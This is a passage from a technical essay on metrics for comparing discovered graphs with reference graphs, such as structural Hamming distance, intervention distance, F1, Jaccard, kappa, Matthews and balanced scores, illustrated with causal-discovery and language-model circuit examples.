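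Dividing by the total number of edges in the two graphs avoids both problems. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people annotate stories as graphs, divides the edit distance between two graphs by the sum of their distances to an empty graph. If only edges count, that sum is P + E, and the result is the ratio that Jiralerspong and colleagues used, which equals one minus F1. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* uses the same denominator.

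A closely related choice is to divide by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the graphs. This is the Jaccard distance:

Jaccard distance = (FP + FN)/(TP + FP + FN)

| Discovered graph | SHD | SHD/N | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 20 | 0.026 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 16 | 0.021 | 0.73 |
| Broad | 30 | 0.038 | 0.67 |
| 20 random edges (expected) | 39 | 0.050 | 0.99 |
| Complete | 760 | 0.974 | 0.97 |

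If d = 1 − F1, the Jaccard distance is 2d/(1 + d), so the two always rank graphs in the same order. Both rank the broad graph slightly above the cautious one, while SHD ranks the cautious one higher.

### Edit distance between circuits

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, used edit distance to predict the side effects of retraining a model. They gave Qwen-2.5-3B, an open-weight language model, logic problems grouped by reasoning pattern, such as inferring "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C". For each pattern, they used gradients to estimate how much every edge contributed to the correct answer, averaged the estimates over several problems, and kept the top edges, a fixed share of the total, as the circuit. They then compared each pair of circuits using a weighted edit distance, a Jaccard distance, and an optimal transport distance, which measures the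 effort of moving the weight in one circuit to where it lies in the other.

In the second half of the experiment, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few problems with one pattern and recorded how much its accuracy on each other pattern changed, in either direction. Patterns with closer circuits interfered with each other more. The correlation between distance and interference was negative for all three distance measures, and it held across different amounts of fine-tuning, random seeds and subsets of the data.

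This design has no reference graph. The evidence for the distance is that it predicts something measured separately, and an empty circuit could not help with that. Keeping the same share of edges for every pattern also removes the advantage of small graphs. If both circuits have k edges and share s of them, the unweighted edit distance is 2(k − s), and for a fixed k, accuracy, F1 and the Jaccard distance also depend only on s. But the agreement between the three measures is weaker support than it looks. As Lei and colleagues define them, the weighted edit distance and the Jaccard distance are equal except for a tiny constant, because the difference between two weights is always the larger minus the smaller.

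Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for 10 language tasks in five models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, but found a similar distance much less informative. In pilot experiments, they rescaled the edges' estimated effects and summed the differences between tasks, but every pair of circuits came out about equally similar. They suspect the cause is the estimates, which rank edges roughly correctly but measure effect sizes poorly. The sum also includes every edge, and the great majority matter to neither task, so differences among near-zero estimates could outweigh the rest.

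For their main results, Hanna and colleagues used intersection over union, which is one minus the Jaccard distance. The median between tasks was 0.11. The circuits contained on average between 0.7% and 3% of the model's edges, depending on the task. Two circuits with 2% of the edges each and an overlap of 0.11 would share about a fifth of their edges, but their similarity computed as one minus SHD/N would still be 97%. Intersection over union is also sensitive to circuit size, because it cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by that of the larger. Circuits with 0.7% and 3% of the edges can score at most about 0.23, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller.

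### Counting wrong causal conclusions

Every score so far treats all wrong edges alike. Peters and Bühlmann proposed the structural intervention distance (SID) because some wrong edges harm predictions about interventions far more than others. To estimate the effect of X on Y from observations alone, an analyst has to correct for whatever influences both. Correcting for all of X's direct causes (its parents in the graph) is always sufficient, but a wrong graph can show the wrong parents. SID is the number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which correcting for X's parents in the discovered graph can give a wrong estimate, if the data come from a system with the reference graph's structure.

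Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) generalise SID in *Adjustment Identification Distance*. They choose a rule for turning a graph into a formula for each causal effect, apply it to the discovered graph, and count the formulas that are incorrect under the reference graph. A rule that uses the parents of X gives SID. The ancestor version uses all ancestors of X (its direct and indirect causes) and predicts no effect wherever the graph has no path from X to Y.

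The grill has 42 ordered pairs of variables, and the two distances give these counts:

| Graph proposed for the grill | SHD | SID | Ancestor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plus an arrow from igniter to cooked meat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, minus the arrow from knob to gas level | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct, with the gas–flame arrow reversed | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Empty | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Complete, in the right order | 15 | 0 | 0 |

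The first three graphs each have one mistake. The extra arrow causes no errors, because correcting for the igniter as well still gives the right answers. Omitting the arrow from the knob gives three errors under the ancestor version, in the knob's effects on the gas, the flame and the meat. Reversing an arrow is worst. One of the reversed graph's errors is to imply that lighting the flame by hand changes the gas level. Peters and Bühlmann give a similar example with five variables, in which a graph with an extra edge and a graph with a reversed edge both have an SHD of 1 but SIDs of 0 and 8.

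The ranking of the trivial answers reverses in the last two rows. Peters and Bühlmann prove that SID is zero exactly when the discovered graph contains every edge of the reference graph, however many others it has. A complete graph in the right order therefore gets a perfect score, even when its SHD is the highest possible. In the worked example, the graph with all 780 edges has an SHD of 760 and an SID of 0. A transformer's components always have a known order, so the whole network, which explains nothing, gets a perfect SID for every circuit.

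Henckel and colleagues show that every distance of their type gives zero to a DAG that contains the reference graph. The ancestor version is also zero whenever the discovered graph allows only orderings that fit the reference graph, so even a chain of 39 edges that visits the 40 components in order would get a perfect score, and anyone could draw that chain without running the model. If the complete graph were the reference instead, the parent version would give the chain 1,444 errors out of a possible 1,560.

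Peters and Bühlmann consider the tolerance of extra edges a statistical matter. Adjusting for unnecessary variables makes an estimate noisier but not wrong, and more data reduces the noise. If extra edges matter, they suggest reporting the difference in edge count alongside SID. For the complete graph, that difference is 760. They also offer a symmetric version, which averages the SID with the one obtained by swapping the two graphs. The complete graph no longer gets a perfect score on this version.

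Among equivalence classes, the complete class leaves the direction of every edge open, so it identifies no causal effects, whereas the empty graph identifies all of them as zero. Henckel and colleagues' distance between the two is the maximum. But two classes that both identify no effects have a distance of zero, even if they have no edge in common. Wahl and Runge consider this a weakness and compare independences instead. For each pair of variables that the discovered graph does not connect directly, they choose a set of other variables that should make the pair independent, then check whether it does so in the reference graph. A complete graph has no unconnected pairs to check, so it again gets a perfect score unless the evaluator also runs the comparison in the other direction. Including every possible independence statement avoids this problem, but the number of statements grows exponentially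 with the size of the graph.

### How far SHD and SID disagree

To check that SID measures what they intended, Peters and Bühlmann drew 20,000 pairs of random graphs, simulated a linear system for each, and found that SID equalled the number of wrongly computed effects in every case. They then compared discovery algorithms on simulated data with 40 variables and 100 observations, where the PC algorithm did best on SHD and worst on SID. PC returns an equivalence class of graphs. With five variables and 100 observations, a random graph had a lower SID than the least favourable member of PC's class in 77 of 100 runs, but it beat PC on SHD in only 8. PC's good SHD scores mostly reflect its success at finding which variables are connected, which it does more reliably than finding the directions.

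Wahl and Runge use a chain of 40 variables, each affecting the next, to show how large the discrepancy can get. Reversing the middle arrow gives an SHD of 1 out of a possible 780. But it removes 400 of the chain's 780 cause-and-effect relations, because none of the first 20 variables affects any of the last 20 in the altered graph.

Both cases depend on reversed arrows, which a circuit cannot have, but the difference between missing and extra edges does apply to circuits. SHD counts the two equally, although when predicting interventions a missing edge can cause serious errors and an extra one is harmless. This favours the broad graph over the cautious one, and is a reason not to treat an SHD of 30 as worse than the empty graph's 20.

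SID and its relatives don't suit circuits well. They score how useful a graph is to someone who can only observe a system, but an interpretability researcher can intervene on any component directly. Henckel and colleagues allow that SHD may be the appropriate distance when the question is only which direct causal relationships exist, and most claims about a circuit's edges address that question.

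## Precision, recall and F1: scores that ignore true negatives

Accuracy and SHD add wrong edges and missed edges together. Precision and recall keep them apart, and neither uses the number of true negatives:

precision = TP/(TP + FP)

recall = TP/(TP + FN)

Recall is the share of reference edges that the method found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that lies closer to the smaller of the two:

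F1 = 2/(1/precision + 1/recall) = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

The Jaccard index, or intersection over union, is one minus the Jaccard distance:

J = TP/(TP + FP + FN)

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) show in *F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* that J = F1/(2 − F1), or equivalently F1 = 2J/(1 + J), so the two scores always rank graphs the same way. Hand and colleagues find J easier to interpret because it is a simple proportion, whereas F1 averages two proportions with different denominators and is not the probability of any event.

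### Scores on the worked example

| Discovered graph | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 20 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 6 | 2 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Broad | 15 | 25 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Complete | 20 | 760 | 0 | 0.026 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 20 random edges (expected) | 0.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

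F1 is higher for the broad graph than for the cautious one, which agrees with the ranking by Jaccard distance. F1 equals 2TP/(P + E), where P is the number of discovered edges and E the number of reference edges. Adding a batch of edges raises F1 if the batch's precision is more than half the current F1. If the broad graph contains all 8 of the cautious graph's edges, then 9 of its 32 other edges are correct, or 28%. Adding those 32 edges raises F1 because 28% is more than half the cautious graph's F1 of 0.43, but it lowers accuracy because fewer than half of them are correct.

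Padding the model with 360 idle components changes nothing in the first three rows. The complete graph's F1 falls to 0.0005 because the graph now includes 79,020 more wrong edges.

### When a graph is empty

The precision of an empty graph is 0/0. Whether its F1 is defined depends on which formula the evaluator uses. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) points out that the harmonic-mean formula is undefined when there are no true positives, but the count-based formula still works. It gives the empty graph an F1 of 0 if the reference graph has any edges.

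Software that computes precision has to return something even when precision is undefined. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, ran the same predictions through a standard library and got 0, 1 or "not a number" for an undefined precision, depending on one setting. The choice can also be built into the code without notice to the user. In gCastle's *Source code for castle.metrics.evaluation*, part of a causal-discovery library, the denominator of the false discovery rate (the share of discovered edges that are wrong) is always at least 1, so an empty graph gets a rate of 0, as if its precision were perfect.

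Suppose a method has precisions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three tasks and returns an empty graph on a fourth. Its average precision is 0.375 if the empty graph counts as 0, 0.625 if it counts as 1, and 0.5 if the evaluator drops the task. If the method had instead returned a poor graph with a precision of 0.2, its average would have been 0.425. A method can therefore raise its average under the last two conventions by returning nothing on its hardest task. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) warns of this incentive and replaces undefined scores with a value that always puts the classifier at a disadvantage, which is 0 for precision.

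The reference graph can be empty too. In the loan-scoring example, the network might use none of the edges that could carry the applicant's postcode to the decision. If the method also returns no edges, TP, FP and FN are all zero and both formulas for F1 give 0/0. By default, the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0 with a warning. Users can change this to 1, or to a missing value that the function leaves out of averages. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025), which adapts F1 to labels with overlapping meanings, gives 1 if both label sets are empty and 0 if only one is.

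The argument for scoring two empty graphs as 1 is that the method gave the right answer, and a 0 would give it the same score as a method that returned only wrong edges. The argument for 0 is that both graphs may be empty because of a fault, such as a threshold set too high for any edge to pass, which a perfect score would hide.

The convention for scoring empty graphs can decide which method ranks higher. Suppose two of ten tasks have an empty reference graph. Method A correctly returns no edges on those two and has an F1 of 0.50 on each of the other eight. Method B returns a few edges on every task and has an F1 of 0.55 on the same eight.

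| Treatment of the two tasks | Restrained | Eager | Always empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two empty graphs score 0 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Two empty graphs score 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Drop undefined scores | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Drop both tasks for every method | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The third row is the most misleading, because it averages the restrained method over eight tasks and the eager one over ten. The eager method's F1 is defined on the two extra tasks, where it is 0. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) avoids the problem by also reporting separate averages for items with empty and non-empty correct answers. For circuits, the number of edges returned on the empty tasks would be more useful than F1, which is 0 whether a method returns one false edge or a thousand.

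### Equal weights and dense graphs

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A more general score, Fβ, has a parameter β that sets the weight of recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP/[(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

The Fβ score counts a missed edge β² times as much as an extra one, so β² plays a similar role to c in an edit distance. The broad graph leads by 0.63 to 0.34 when β = 2, but the cautious graph leads by 0.58 to 0.42 when β = 0.5. The broad graph's advantage on F1 therefore depends on treating the two kinds of error as equally serious.

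F1 also depends on density, even though N is not in the formula. In one of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, a classifier found 80% of the positives and wrongly included 10% of the negatives at every density. Its precision fell from 0.889 when half the cases were positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand was, and its F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.016. This matters to anyone checking the output, because only about one in 126 proposed edges would be correct at the lower density. But it also means that an F1 of 0.5 is much harder to reach on a sparse circuit than on a dense one.

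The complete graph has an F1 of 2E/(N + E), so it scores well when the true graph is dense. With five variables in a fixed order there are N = 10 candidate edges, and if E = 5 of them are real, the complete graph has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A graph with 4 edges, 3 of them correct, also gets 0.67, although the complete graph can be drawn without knowing anything about which edges are real.

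Published results on the Arctic sea ice graph show the same effect. Filling in every cell gives an F1 of 0.48, higher than the 0.33 of Llama3-8b-Instruct's nine-edge graph and not far below GPT-4o's 0.57. The problem is usually small for circuits, because the complete graph's F1 is only 0.06 at a density of 3%, but at a density of 20% that F1 rises to 0.33.

### Reversed and partly matching edges

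In causal discovery, F1 depends on how the evaluator counts a reversed arrow, just as SHD does. For the gas grill with one arrow reversed, it can take three values:

| Treatment of the reversed arrow | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore direction | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Count one missed edge | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Count one missed edge and one extra edge | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

*Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 11 algorithms, counts a reversed edge as a false negative. gCastle counts reversed edges as errors in its false discovery rate. The library behind causal-learn's *Evaluations* page computes precision and recall twice, once for which variables are connected and once for the arrows, so readers can tell a wrong direction from a wrong connection.

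Undirected edges also need a scoring rule. Montagna and colleagues assume that an undirected edge points the right way whenever it could. Rehak, Falkenstein and colleagues note in *Metrics for the Evaluation of Learned Causal Graphs Based on Ground Truth* that the usual F1 ignores undirected edges. If an algorithm found all six of the grill's connections but left two undirected, its F1 would be 1.00 under Montagna and colleagues' assumption and 0.80 if the undirected edges were ignored. Rehak and colleagues propose an edit distance to which an undirected edge adds less than half as much as a wrong one.

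A discovered circuit can't reverse an edge, but it can match one partially. Suppose the reference circuit connects an MLP to an attention head's query and key inputs, and the discovered circuit connects the same MLP to the head's key and value inputs. If the evaluator keeps the three inputs separate, one edge is correct, one is extra and one is missing, so F1 is 0.5. If the evaluator merges them first, as in the INTERPBENCH evaluation, the circuits match perfectly.

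### Pooling and averaging

An evaluator with several tasks can average their F1 scores to describe performance on a typical task, or add up all the counts and compute F1 once to describe performance on a typical edge. Suppose a method finds 9 edges of a 10-edge circuit and also returns one wrong edge, then finds 300 edges of a 1,000-edge circuit and also returns 300 wrong ones. The two F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.375, which average 0.64. The pooled F1 is only 0.38, because nearly all the edges belong to the larger circuit.

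A third calculation averages precision and recall over the tasks and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for both this score and the average of F1 scores. They prove that this score is never lower than the average of F1 scores and can be up to 0.5 higher. For example, a useless method might return one correct edge on one task and the complete graph on another, where both tasks have the reference density of the worked example. Its F1 scores are 0.10 and 0.05. Its average precision is 0.51 and its average recall is 0.53, so their harmonic mean is 0.52, which is higher than the broad graph's F1. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, and at least stating which formula was used.

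Some library settings can make F1 count true negatives. The usual F1 is calculated only for the "present" class. If an evaluator passes the cells of an adjacency matrix to scikit-learn and asks for a "micro" or "macro" average, the function treats "absent" as a second class with its own F1. The micro average then equals accuracy, so the empty graph in the worked example gets a "micro F1" of 0.974. Its macro average is 0.49, the mean of its F1 scores on present edges (0) and absent edges (0.987).

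### Overlap between repeated runs

Swapping the discovered and reference graphs turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so precision and recall trade values and F1 stays the same. F1 can therefore measure agreement between two graphs when neither is the reference. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) describes it as the number of shared items divided by the average size of the two sets, which statisticians already knew as the Dice coefficient.

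The same work prefers the Jaccard index because the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, satisfies the triangle inequality and 1 − F1 does not. Suppose one circuit contains only edge a, another only edge b, and a third both. Then 1 − F1 is 1 between the first two circuits but 1/3 between each of them and the third, so the distances through the third circuit add up to only 2/3. This makes 1 − F1 awkward for mapping or clustering circuits by distance.

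In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used the Jaccard index to test whether EAP-IG, a circuit-discovery method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, finds the same circuit when the prompts are resampled. They studied GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples (random draws from the original prompts, with repeats allowed), ran EAP-IG on each and compared every pair of resulting circuits.

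The mean overlap was 0.561, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.72. It ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned model on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement, where every sample gave the same circuit. Newly generated datasets gave a mean of 0.790 and paraphrased prompts 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under bootstrap resampling is at least 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task they list, only GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement reaches that threshold.

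Some of the instability may come from failed searches rather than from rival explanations that all work. On indirect object identification, the bootstrap circuits in Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The Jaccard index is also sensitive to single edges when circuits are small. When Méloux and colleagues varied the method's settings on this task in the instruction-tuned model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.71, which is below the suggested minimum.

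Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, using many different settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 candidate edges appeared in any circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A score that counts true negatives would hide this variation, because any two circuits agree on at least 98.5% of the candidate edges.

Better methods can reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a modified method, CEAP, gives more consistent circuits than EAP-IG on resampled data while reproducing the model's behaviour about equally well. It also finds that different prompt templates activate different circuits, so a dataset that mixes templates adds variation. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reached a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 random seeds. When circuits vary between runs, *Many Circuits, One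 Mechanism* recommends running the method at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In its experiments, 27% to 79% of edges were missing from at least one of three runs.

A low Jaccard index can also result from a difference in circuit size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a median overlap of 0.53 between seeds on indirect object identification, but a median of 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. The runs mostly shared a core set of edges and differed in how many others they included.

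A method that returned the complete graph every time would have an overlap of 1, so high overlap is not always evidence of agreement. The overlap of 0.53 in *Circuit Condensation* is 205 times what random circuits of the same sizes would get. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), repeated extractions had a higher overlap, 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse models, random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. Random selections overlap that much only when they include most of the candidates.

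## Kappa, Matthews correlation and balanced scores

The F1 score of random guessing rises with the density of the reference graph, so F1 has no fixed baseline for chance. Another family of scores counts true negatives but corrects for the agreement that sparsity alone produces. On these scores, random guessing averages zero at any density.

### Cohen's kappa

Psychologists first used Cohen's kappa to measure how far two judges agree. It compares accuracy with p_e, the agreement expected by chance:

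kappa = (accuracy − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

p_e is the probability that the two judges would agree on a given edge if one marked P of the N candidate edges and the other marked E, independently and at random. They would both mark the edge with probability (P/N)(E/N) and both leave it out with probability (1 − P/N)(1 − E/N), so p_e is the sum of these two probabilities.

The broad graph (15 of 40 edges correct) agrees with the reference circuit on 750 of the 780 candidates. A random graph with 40 edges would agree on about 722. The broad graph therefore exceeds chance by 28 agreements out of a possible 58, which gives a kappa of 0.48. The empty graph agrees on 760, but that is also the chance level for a graph with no edges, so its kappa is 0.

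Medical researchers have long complained about this correction. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes, one of which is that two judges can agree on nearly every case and still get a low kappa if almost all the cases belong to one category. The cautious graph (6 of 8 edges correct), for example, has 97.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.42. If half the candidates were real edges, the same 16 errors, split evenly between extra and missing edges, would give a kappa of 0.96. This sensitivity is a nuisance for a clinician who wants to know how often two doctors agree, but it is the purpose of the correction when scoring a sparse circuit, because the 97.9% consists almost entirely of edges that both graphs leave out.

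The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when the judges mark different numbers of cases than when they mark the same number. In sparse graphs this effect almost disappears. With 15 true positives, 755 true negatives and 10 errors, kappa is 0.743 if the errors are split evenly between missing and extra edges, and 0.744 if they are all extra edges.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Matthews introduced his coefficient in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of 0s and 1s, here the cells of the two adjacency matrices:

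MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√[P × E × (N − P) × (N − E)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Its formula gives 0/0 for the empty graph, where P = 0, and for the complete graph, where N − P = 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the zero counts with a tiny number and let it shrink to zero, which gives 0. This convention has a better basis than the ones for undefined precision, since the limit is 0 whatever mix of correct and wrong edges the tiny counts represent. If both graphs are empty, Chicco and Jurman assign 1. Kappa is undefined only when both graphs are empty or both are complete.

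The worked example gives these scores, including two balanced scores defined below:

| Discovered graph | Kappa | Matthews | Balanced accuracy | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Broad | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Complete | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 random edges (expected) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

All four scores put the broad graph above the cautious one, as F1 does, and both above the trivial answers.

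### How kappa and Matthews differ

A random graph with P edges has an expected precision of E/N and an expected recall of P/N. Subtracting these and rescaling so that a perfect value is still 1 gives a corrected precision and a corrected recall:

corrected precision = (precision − E/N)/(1 − E/N)

corrected recall = (recall − P/N)/(1 − P/N)

*Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that kappa is the harmonic mean of two quantities and the Matthews correlation is their geometric mean. A little algebra shows that these quantities are precision and recall, each corrected for chance, so kappa is F1 computed from the corrected values. For the broad graph, the correction lowers precision from 0.375 to 0.359 and recall from 0.75 to 0.737.

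The two means are equal when the discovered graph has as many edges as the reference graph. Otherwise, for any graph better than chance, the Matthews coefficient is higher than kappa, because one low term reduces a geometric mean less than a harmonic mean. A graph whose only edge is one of the 20 reference edges has perfect precision and a recall of 0.05. Its kappa is 0.09 and its Matthews coefficient is 0.22.

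This can change which method wins. The 2024 study of language models reported enough counts to compute the scores for its car insurance graph (52 edges in 729 cells) and its Arctic sea ice graph (46 in 144):

| Graph and model | Correct/proposed | F1 | Kappa | Matthews | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, Llama3-8b-Instruct | 17/64 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Insurance, GPT-4o | 35/153 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
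| Sea ice, Llama3-8b-Instruct | 9/9 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Sea ice, GPT-4o | 29/56 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

On the insurance graph, accuracy was higher for Llama3-8b-Instruct, but every score in the table reverses that ranking. On the sea ice graph, only the Matthews correlation ranks the nine-edge answer first. Correcting for chance also removes F1's weakness on this denser graph, since an answer that fills in every cell gets a kappa of 0.

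Delgado and Tibau recommend against kappa because in some unbalanced cases it gives the worse classifier the higher score. Their evidence is strongest where one classifier is plainly worse. In the sea ice case, which answer is worse depends on whether someone wants most of the graph or only reliable edges, and the two coefficients rank the answers differently. Delgado and Tibau also cite researchers who defend kappa as long as the reader sees how many cases each judge marked. For a circuit, that means printing P and E next to the score.

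### Balanced accuracy and the balanced scoring function

Balanced accuracy, which exposed the empty output of TCDF in the Granger-causality study, has this formula:

balanced accuracy = ½[TP/E + TN/(N − E)]

Constantinou built his balanced scoring function on the same idea. He assumes that an arrow is harder to find the rarer arrows are, and likewise for a missing arrow, so he weights each count by the inverse of how common its class is in the true graph:

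BSF = ½[TP/E + TN/(N − E) − FP/(N − E) − FN/E]

Write TPR for the true-positive rate TP/E, which is recall, and FPR for the false-positive rate FP/(N − E). Then FN/E = 1 − TPR and TN/(N − E) = 1 − FPR, so

BSF = ½[TPR + (1 − FPR) − FPR − (1 − TPR)] = TPR − FPR.

The empty graph has true and false positive rates of 0 and the complete graph has both at 1, so each scores 0. The function equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, call the same quantity bookmaker informedness and trace it to Youden in 1950 and Peirce in 1884.

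Constantinou adds a rule for causal discovery that gives an algorithm half credit when it joins the right two variables but reverses the arrow or leaves it undirected. He considered a heavier penalty for reversal, but objected that this would reward algorithms for not attempting a direction. Under this rule, the complete graph scores 0 only if the arrows between truly connected variables point the right way. In his ten-variable example, a complete graph with half of those arrows reversed scores −0.25. Circuits don't need the rule because their directions are known.

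Adding a batch of edges raises accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, but the condition for raising the balanced score is much weaker. A correct edge adds 1/E and a wrong one subtracts 1/(N − E), so a batch raises the score whenever its precision is above the density of the reference graph, which is 2.6% in the worked example. If the broad method returned another 100 edges, of which 3 were correct, its balanced score would rise from 0.72 to 0.74, although its overall precision would drop from 38% to 13%, kappa from 0.48 to 0.19 and Matthews from 0.51 to 0.30.

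### When true negatives grow without bound

As idle components raise N, E/N and P/N shrink towards zero, and corrected precision and recall approach the ordinary ones. The limits follow directly:

- kappa tends to the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is F1;
- Matthews tends to their geometric mean, √(precision × recall);
- the balanced score tends to recall, because FP/(N − E) tends to zero.

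| Broad graph | N = 780 | N = 79,800 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.482 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Matthews | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| Balanced score | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Hripcsak and Rothschild used the first limit in 2005 to justify F1 as a measure of agreement when nobody can count the true negatives. For instance, two web searches agree on an unknown number of pages that neither returned. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, illustrates the argument with 227 joint positives and 81 disagreements. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 joint negatives and rises towards the F1 of 0.849 as the joint negatives increase to nearly 40,000.

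*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement measures, criticizes F1 for ignoring joint negatives and proposes rescaling it to 2F1 − 1 so that its range is comparable with those of other measures. This treats an F1 of 0.5 as neutral, although it is far above chance in a sparse graph. The rescaled score would be 0 for the broad graph and −0.95 for random edges. Kappa has a much better zero point because it is 0 when agreement is at chance level.

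Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the second limit, and a later revision adds a computer-checked proof. His example is object detection, where the number of boxes a program correctly did not draw is practically unlimited and depends on how the image is divided. Crall found that ecologists had noted the limit before him. They call a site where neither of two species occurs a "double zero", and they wanted measures that would not change when someone added swamps and city streets to a survey of meadow flowers. Idle components add true negatives to a circuit evaluation in the same way that those sites add double zeros to the survey.

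At the densities usual for circuits, kappa and Matthews add little information to precision and recall. Their main advantage over F1 is on dense graphs. With 5 real edges among 10 candidates, the complete graph and a graph with 3 of its 4 edges correct have the same F1, but their kappas are 0 and 0.40.

### A high balanced score with 8% precision

The third limit has a worse consequence because wrong edges don't affect recall, so on a large sparse graph they barely affect the balanced score either. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) makes the same criticism of balanced accuracy, which cannot reveal poor precision when one class is rare.

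Suppose a graph has 100 components and 10 real edges, and every ordered pair of components is a candidate edge, so N = 9,900. One method finds 9 of the real edges and adds 100 false ones, while another finds 5 and adds no false ones.

| Discovered graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa | Matthews | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 real edges, 100 false | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
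| 5 real edges, none false | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The 100 false edges lower the first method's balanced score by only 0.01, because they are 1% of the 9,890 absent edges. The method could return 3,956 false edges before its score fell to 0.50, the second method's score, and about one in 440 of its proposed edges would then be real.

Chicco and colleagues discuss a medical test with the same profile. It detects 100 of 101 sick patients but also flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones, giving it an informedness of 0.94, a precision of 0.02 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.136. They point out that the test is still useful because a positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before and a negative result practically rules it out. Likewise, the 109 proposed edges would make a useful shortlist. But the graph would be misleading as a finished explanation because 11 of every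 12 edges are false, which its score of 0.89 does not reflect.

### The test on 373 learned graphs

Constantinou tested his function on the same 373 graphs for which he rescaled SHD. The algorithms had learned these graphs from simulated data, some of it noisy, for networks of 8 to 109 variables. He sorted the graphs from best to worst by balanced score and plotted the other metrics in the same order.

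None of the other metrics followed the order closely. The rescaled SHD placed the 147th graph below almost all the graphs ranked after it. Precision placed the graphs ranked 337th to 340th above almost all the others. Those four were probably sparse graphs with mostly correct edges and low recall, which the balanced score penalizes most.

The experiment shows that the choice of metric changes the ranking of real algorithm outputs. It can't show which ranking is better, because Constantinou measures every disagreement against his own scoring function and uses no outside standard, such as how well each graph predicts the effects of interventions.

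Only the last of the 373 graphs scored below zero, which is the score of an empty or complete graph. Constantinou considers this fixed baseline an important advantage, and it makes a negative score easy to interpret. A positive score is less impressive because, ignoring the half credit for reversed arrows, a graph gets one whenever its precision is higher than the density of the true graph. Any algorithm that learns something from its data should achieve that.

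### Matthews or F1?

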